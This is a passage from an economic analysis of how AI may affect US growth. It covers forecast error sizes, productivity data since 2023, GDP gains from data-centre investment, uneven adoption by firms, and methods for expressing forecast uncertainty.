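An effect of 0.1 percentage points on annual growth, the size of CBO's allowance for AI, would be too small to distinguish from the typical forecast error of 1.2 points. An effect of half a point would also be too small, although it would be worth 2.5% of GDP by the fifth year. An effect of 2 points would probably stand out, but it would still not meet a common rule of thumb that requires twice the typical error, or 2.4 points. Even if growth were unexpectedly high, that alone would not show that AI was the cause.

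The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because analysts can explain some errors afterwards. They can check whether a recession occurred or more people worked than expected, and then look at productivity alone. But productivity data are noisy too. By the calculation used for the computer boom, a lasting half-point change could take 36 years to stand out from the noise.

CBO does not publish accuracy figures for its growth forecasts beyond five years, and the five-year error is only a rough guide to longer horizons. The published figures suggest that errors tend to persist from year to year. The root mean square error is 1.3 percentage points for growth over one year and 1.2 points for average growth over each period from two to five years. If each year's error were independent of the last, the errors would mostly cancel and the five-year figure would be about 0.6 points.

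How much this matters over thirty years depends on whether the errors persist. If each five-year period brings a new, independent error of 1.2 points, the typical error in average growth over thirty years is about 0.5 points, and GDP ends up about 16% above or below the forecast. If the same error lasts all thirty years, a 1.2-point underestimate leaves GDP 43% above the forecast. An AI effect of half a point a year would be about as large as a typical error in the first case and less than half as large in the second. Müller and colleagues' long-run ranges are closer to the second case. Their two-thirds range for US growth per person over fifty years extends about one point either side of its midpoint, whereas independent errors of CBO's size would give about 0.4 points.

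### Productivity since 2023

The best-known forecasts from 2023 and 2024 are averages over about ten years, so early results can show which are on pace, but a slow start can't refute them. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in July that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (reported in Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points a year would already have added about 4.5% if the gains had begun immediately, while Acemoglu's estimate implies a few tenths of a per cent. Furman's figure is much closer to Acemoglu's, but it is one economist's judgement and the gains may come later. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some in Silicon Valley imagine.

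Measured productivity growth has recovered from a weak period, but so far only to about its normal rate. BLS reports growth of 2.3% a year since late 2019, barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. The most recent figures are also unstable. BLS first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.6% and soon revised it to 4.9%. It also raised its estimate of growth over the year to that quarter from 2.1%, first published in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%.

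Economists disagree about whether AI caused the improvement. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, though they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects eventually.

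Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which was falling by mid-2026 according to his figures. If he is right, output per hour rose because workers had more equipment or because firms used it more fully. Stronger data for the third quarter arrived after Mihov's calculation, but they measure output per hour, so they can't show whether he is right. Carollo and colleagues provide stronger evidence that AI didn't cause the gains, because they found that the improvement began before firms used it.

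Two forecasts of total growth can be given an early check, though neither was about AI. In February 2023, CBO forecast that growth would average 1.9% over five years, with about a two-thirds chance that the average would fall between 0.6% and 3.1%. According to CRFB, the economy grew by about 2.5% in fiscal 2025 and 2.2% in fiscal 2026, above the central forecast but well inside the range. The Council of Economic Advisers was less accurate. In an analysis of tax and tariff policy, it projected growth of roughly 4% a year from 2025 to 2028, but by fiscal 2026 real GDP was more than 2% below the level it had projected.

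### What data-centre spending adds to GDP

Investment can raise GDP before anyone uses AI productively, because building a data centre employs people and uses materials. Furman (2026) estimated this effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, using the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. The estimate assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which GDP excludes because they are produced abroad. The remaining quarter adds about 0.3% to GDP directly, roughly the same as the total gain in Furman's full simulation.

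The accompanying rise in share prices made households richer and encouraged them to spend. With that included, GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower than without the boom. Furman left out any productivity gains, calling the signs of them "debatable and not large".

Furman's figure, a 0.3% gain since the boom began in mid-2024, is a little over 0.1 points a year, almost the same as CBO's allowance for AI. This doesn't confirm CBO's forecast, because CBO's figure describes workers and machines producing more, while Furman's describes extra demand, which can disappear. If investment stayed at the 1.6% of GDP above trend that it was due to reach by the end of 2026, GDP would be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028, and the effect would then level off. If the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares vanished, growth in the model would be about half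 a point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

The model may understate these effects. Furman cautions in *What If?* that it tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it from calm periods, and that it handles supply chains and the financial system poorly. But trade data suggest that the import share may be higher than 75%, which could lower the estimate.

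The boom has strained other parts of the economy. Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. This fits Brainard's account of AI crowding out other investment, though factory and office construction may have fallen for other reasons. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, found that AI demand had raised the price of inputs such as memory chips and that consumers were starting to pay more for electronics. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs thinks AI's boost to US growth is nearing its peak. That would not mean that the productivity gains were ending, because most firms have barely begun to see them.

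### Adoption and hiring

Carollo and colleagues find that AI use is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Similarly, Furman told Feng that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and are much more productive, but that most have not adopted it on any scale. He said that others have hired people to experiment with it but have no extra output yet, so their measured productivity has fallen.

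An invented example shows how such a mix can hide a large effect. Suppose that, among firms of equal size, 10% become 20% more productive, another 20% become 5% less productive while they experiment, and the rest do not change. Average productivity rises by only 1%. If the experimenters later match the first group, the gain rises to 6%, with no improvement in the technology. Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a J-curve. The idea is plausible but hard to test early, because a technology that will never raise productivity also starts with losses and no gains.

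Hiring data are no clearer. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, noted that US job creation had been close to zero over the previous year. Growth in the labour force had also been close to zero, so employers had few additional people to hire, and AI need not explain the weak job creation. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but describe the overall effects as small and mixed. Mihov told Feng that companies blaming AI for job cuts were mostly correcting for having hired too many people during and after the pandemic.

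### Why capability forecasts erred the other way

Many forecasters underestimated AI progress during the same period that official forecasters were overestimating British productivity growth. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well the best model would do a year later on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13%, but the best model scored 50%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

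Some forecasts overestimated AI's progress, including those Steinhardt's forecasters made about recognising images altered to fool the model. Still, the large errors in the mathematics forecasts matter for economic forecasts, because estimates of AI's effect on growth depend on the share of tasks it can do. In 2026, Carollo and colleagues cited the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI was speeding up research.

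Better models don't raise GDP by themselves. Capability tests measure what the best system can do on a well-defined task, while productivity statistics cover the output of all firms, including those that have never used AI. A proof of a famous theorem adds almost nothing to GDP in the year someone finds it, even if it becomes valuable decades later. When AI speeds up one part of a job, the other parts still take as long as before.

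In radiology, for example, forecasters correctly predicted that AI would be able to read scans, but they were wrong that this would make radiologists useless. Mihov told Feng that hospitals now want more radiologists, because each can handle more images with AI's help.

Firms may also need to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) described how factories built around one large central engine gained little from electricity until manufacturers redesigned them. AI could spread faster, since firms can start using software without replacing their buildings. But changing who does what, and who is responsible for mistakes, can still take years.

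A forecaster who underestimates AI's abilities may still predict its effect on growth correctly, or even overestimate it. For example, if the forecaster assumes that AI can do half as many tasks as it really can, and that firms will adopt it twice as fast as they really do, the two errors cancel.

### Ways of stating the uncertainty

The simplest method is to put a range around the forecast based on the size of past errors, as CBO does. CBO's range for five-year growth fits the past well. Its forecasts from 1979 to 2018 had a root mean square error of 1.1 points. If the errors followed a bell curve, the middle two-thirds would span 2.2 points, and they actually spanned 1.9. This is a weak test, because CBO calculated both the root mean square error and the actual spread from the same errors. Breaks in trend are another problem, because they made the standard ranges in Müller and Watson's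 simulations too narrow.

Forecasters can allow for such a break by adding scenarios with probabilities. Suppose growth without AI would average 1.8%, with CBO's usual error of 1.2 points, and assign AI an invented 60% chance of adding 0.1 points, a 30% chance of adding 0.5 and a 10% chance of adding 2.0. The average forecast rises by 0.4 points, to 2.2%, and the typical error grows slightly, to 1.3 points. But the chance that growth exceeds 4% a year rises from 3% to 9%. Readers would miss that change if they saw only the range expected to contain growth two-thirds of the time, so forecasters should publish the probability of very high growth separately.

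Wachter and Wachter's model assigns a 50% chance, in each year of a two-year period, to another productivity boom as large as the first. If the two years are independent, there is a 25% chance that no further boom occurs in either year. Karger and colleagues' survey also asked for the probability of each scenario, so its answers can be scored.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 14% chance, as the surveyed economists did for rapid AI progress, scores 0.02 if it doesn't happen and 0.74 if it does. One result proves little, because events with a 14% chance should happen about one time in seven. The mathematics olympiad result is a reason for caution about relying on expert probabilities,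 but it is also a single event.

Forecasters can also name in advance the data that would change their minds. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen, 2026) examines publicly available data for judging AI's impact. Data-centre spending is a poor indicator because it reflects what investors expect. Total factor productivity is better, although the government can't measure it directly. Intensive AI use by firms outside the technology industry would be a useful early sign. Labour's share of income matters for tax revenue, and BLS reports that it fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. It had been declining long before generative AI, so a forecaster would need to state how much further it must fall to count as evidence of AI's impact.

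A fixed date for revising the forecast makes it harder to keep waiting for a recovery or a boom. The forecaster also needs a rule for how much to revise it. One option is the rule Edge and colleagues found in forecasts from the 1990s, which is to treat about a ninth of each year's surprise as lasting. Under that rule, seven years of 2.3% growth would raise a 2019 trend estimate of 1.5% to about 2.0%, the same as the economists' median forecast of productivity growth in Karger and colleagues' survey. The forecaster can apply the rule without knowing whether AI caused the improvement.

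Castle and colleagues came closest to testing such rules. They found that quick corrections for recent errors would have improved the OBR's five-year forecasts of British productivity. But their test covered a lasting slowdown, and a rule that responds quickly could do badly if AI investment produced two strong years followed by a slump. Large data revisions are another reason to wait for several quarters of data before making a big change.
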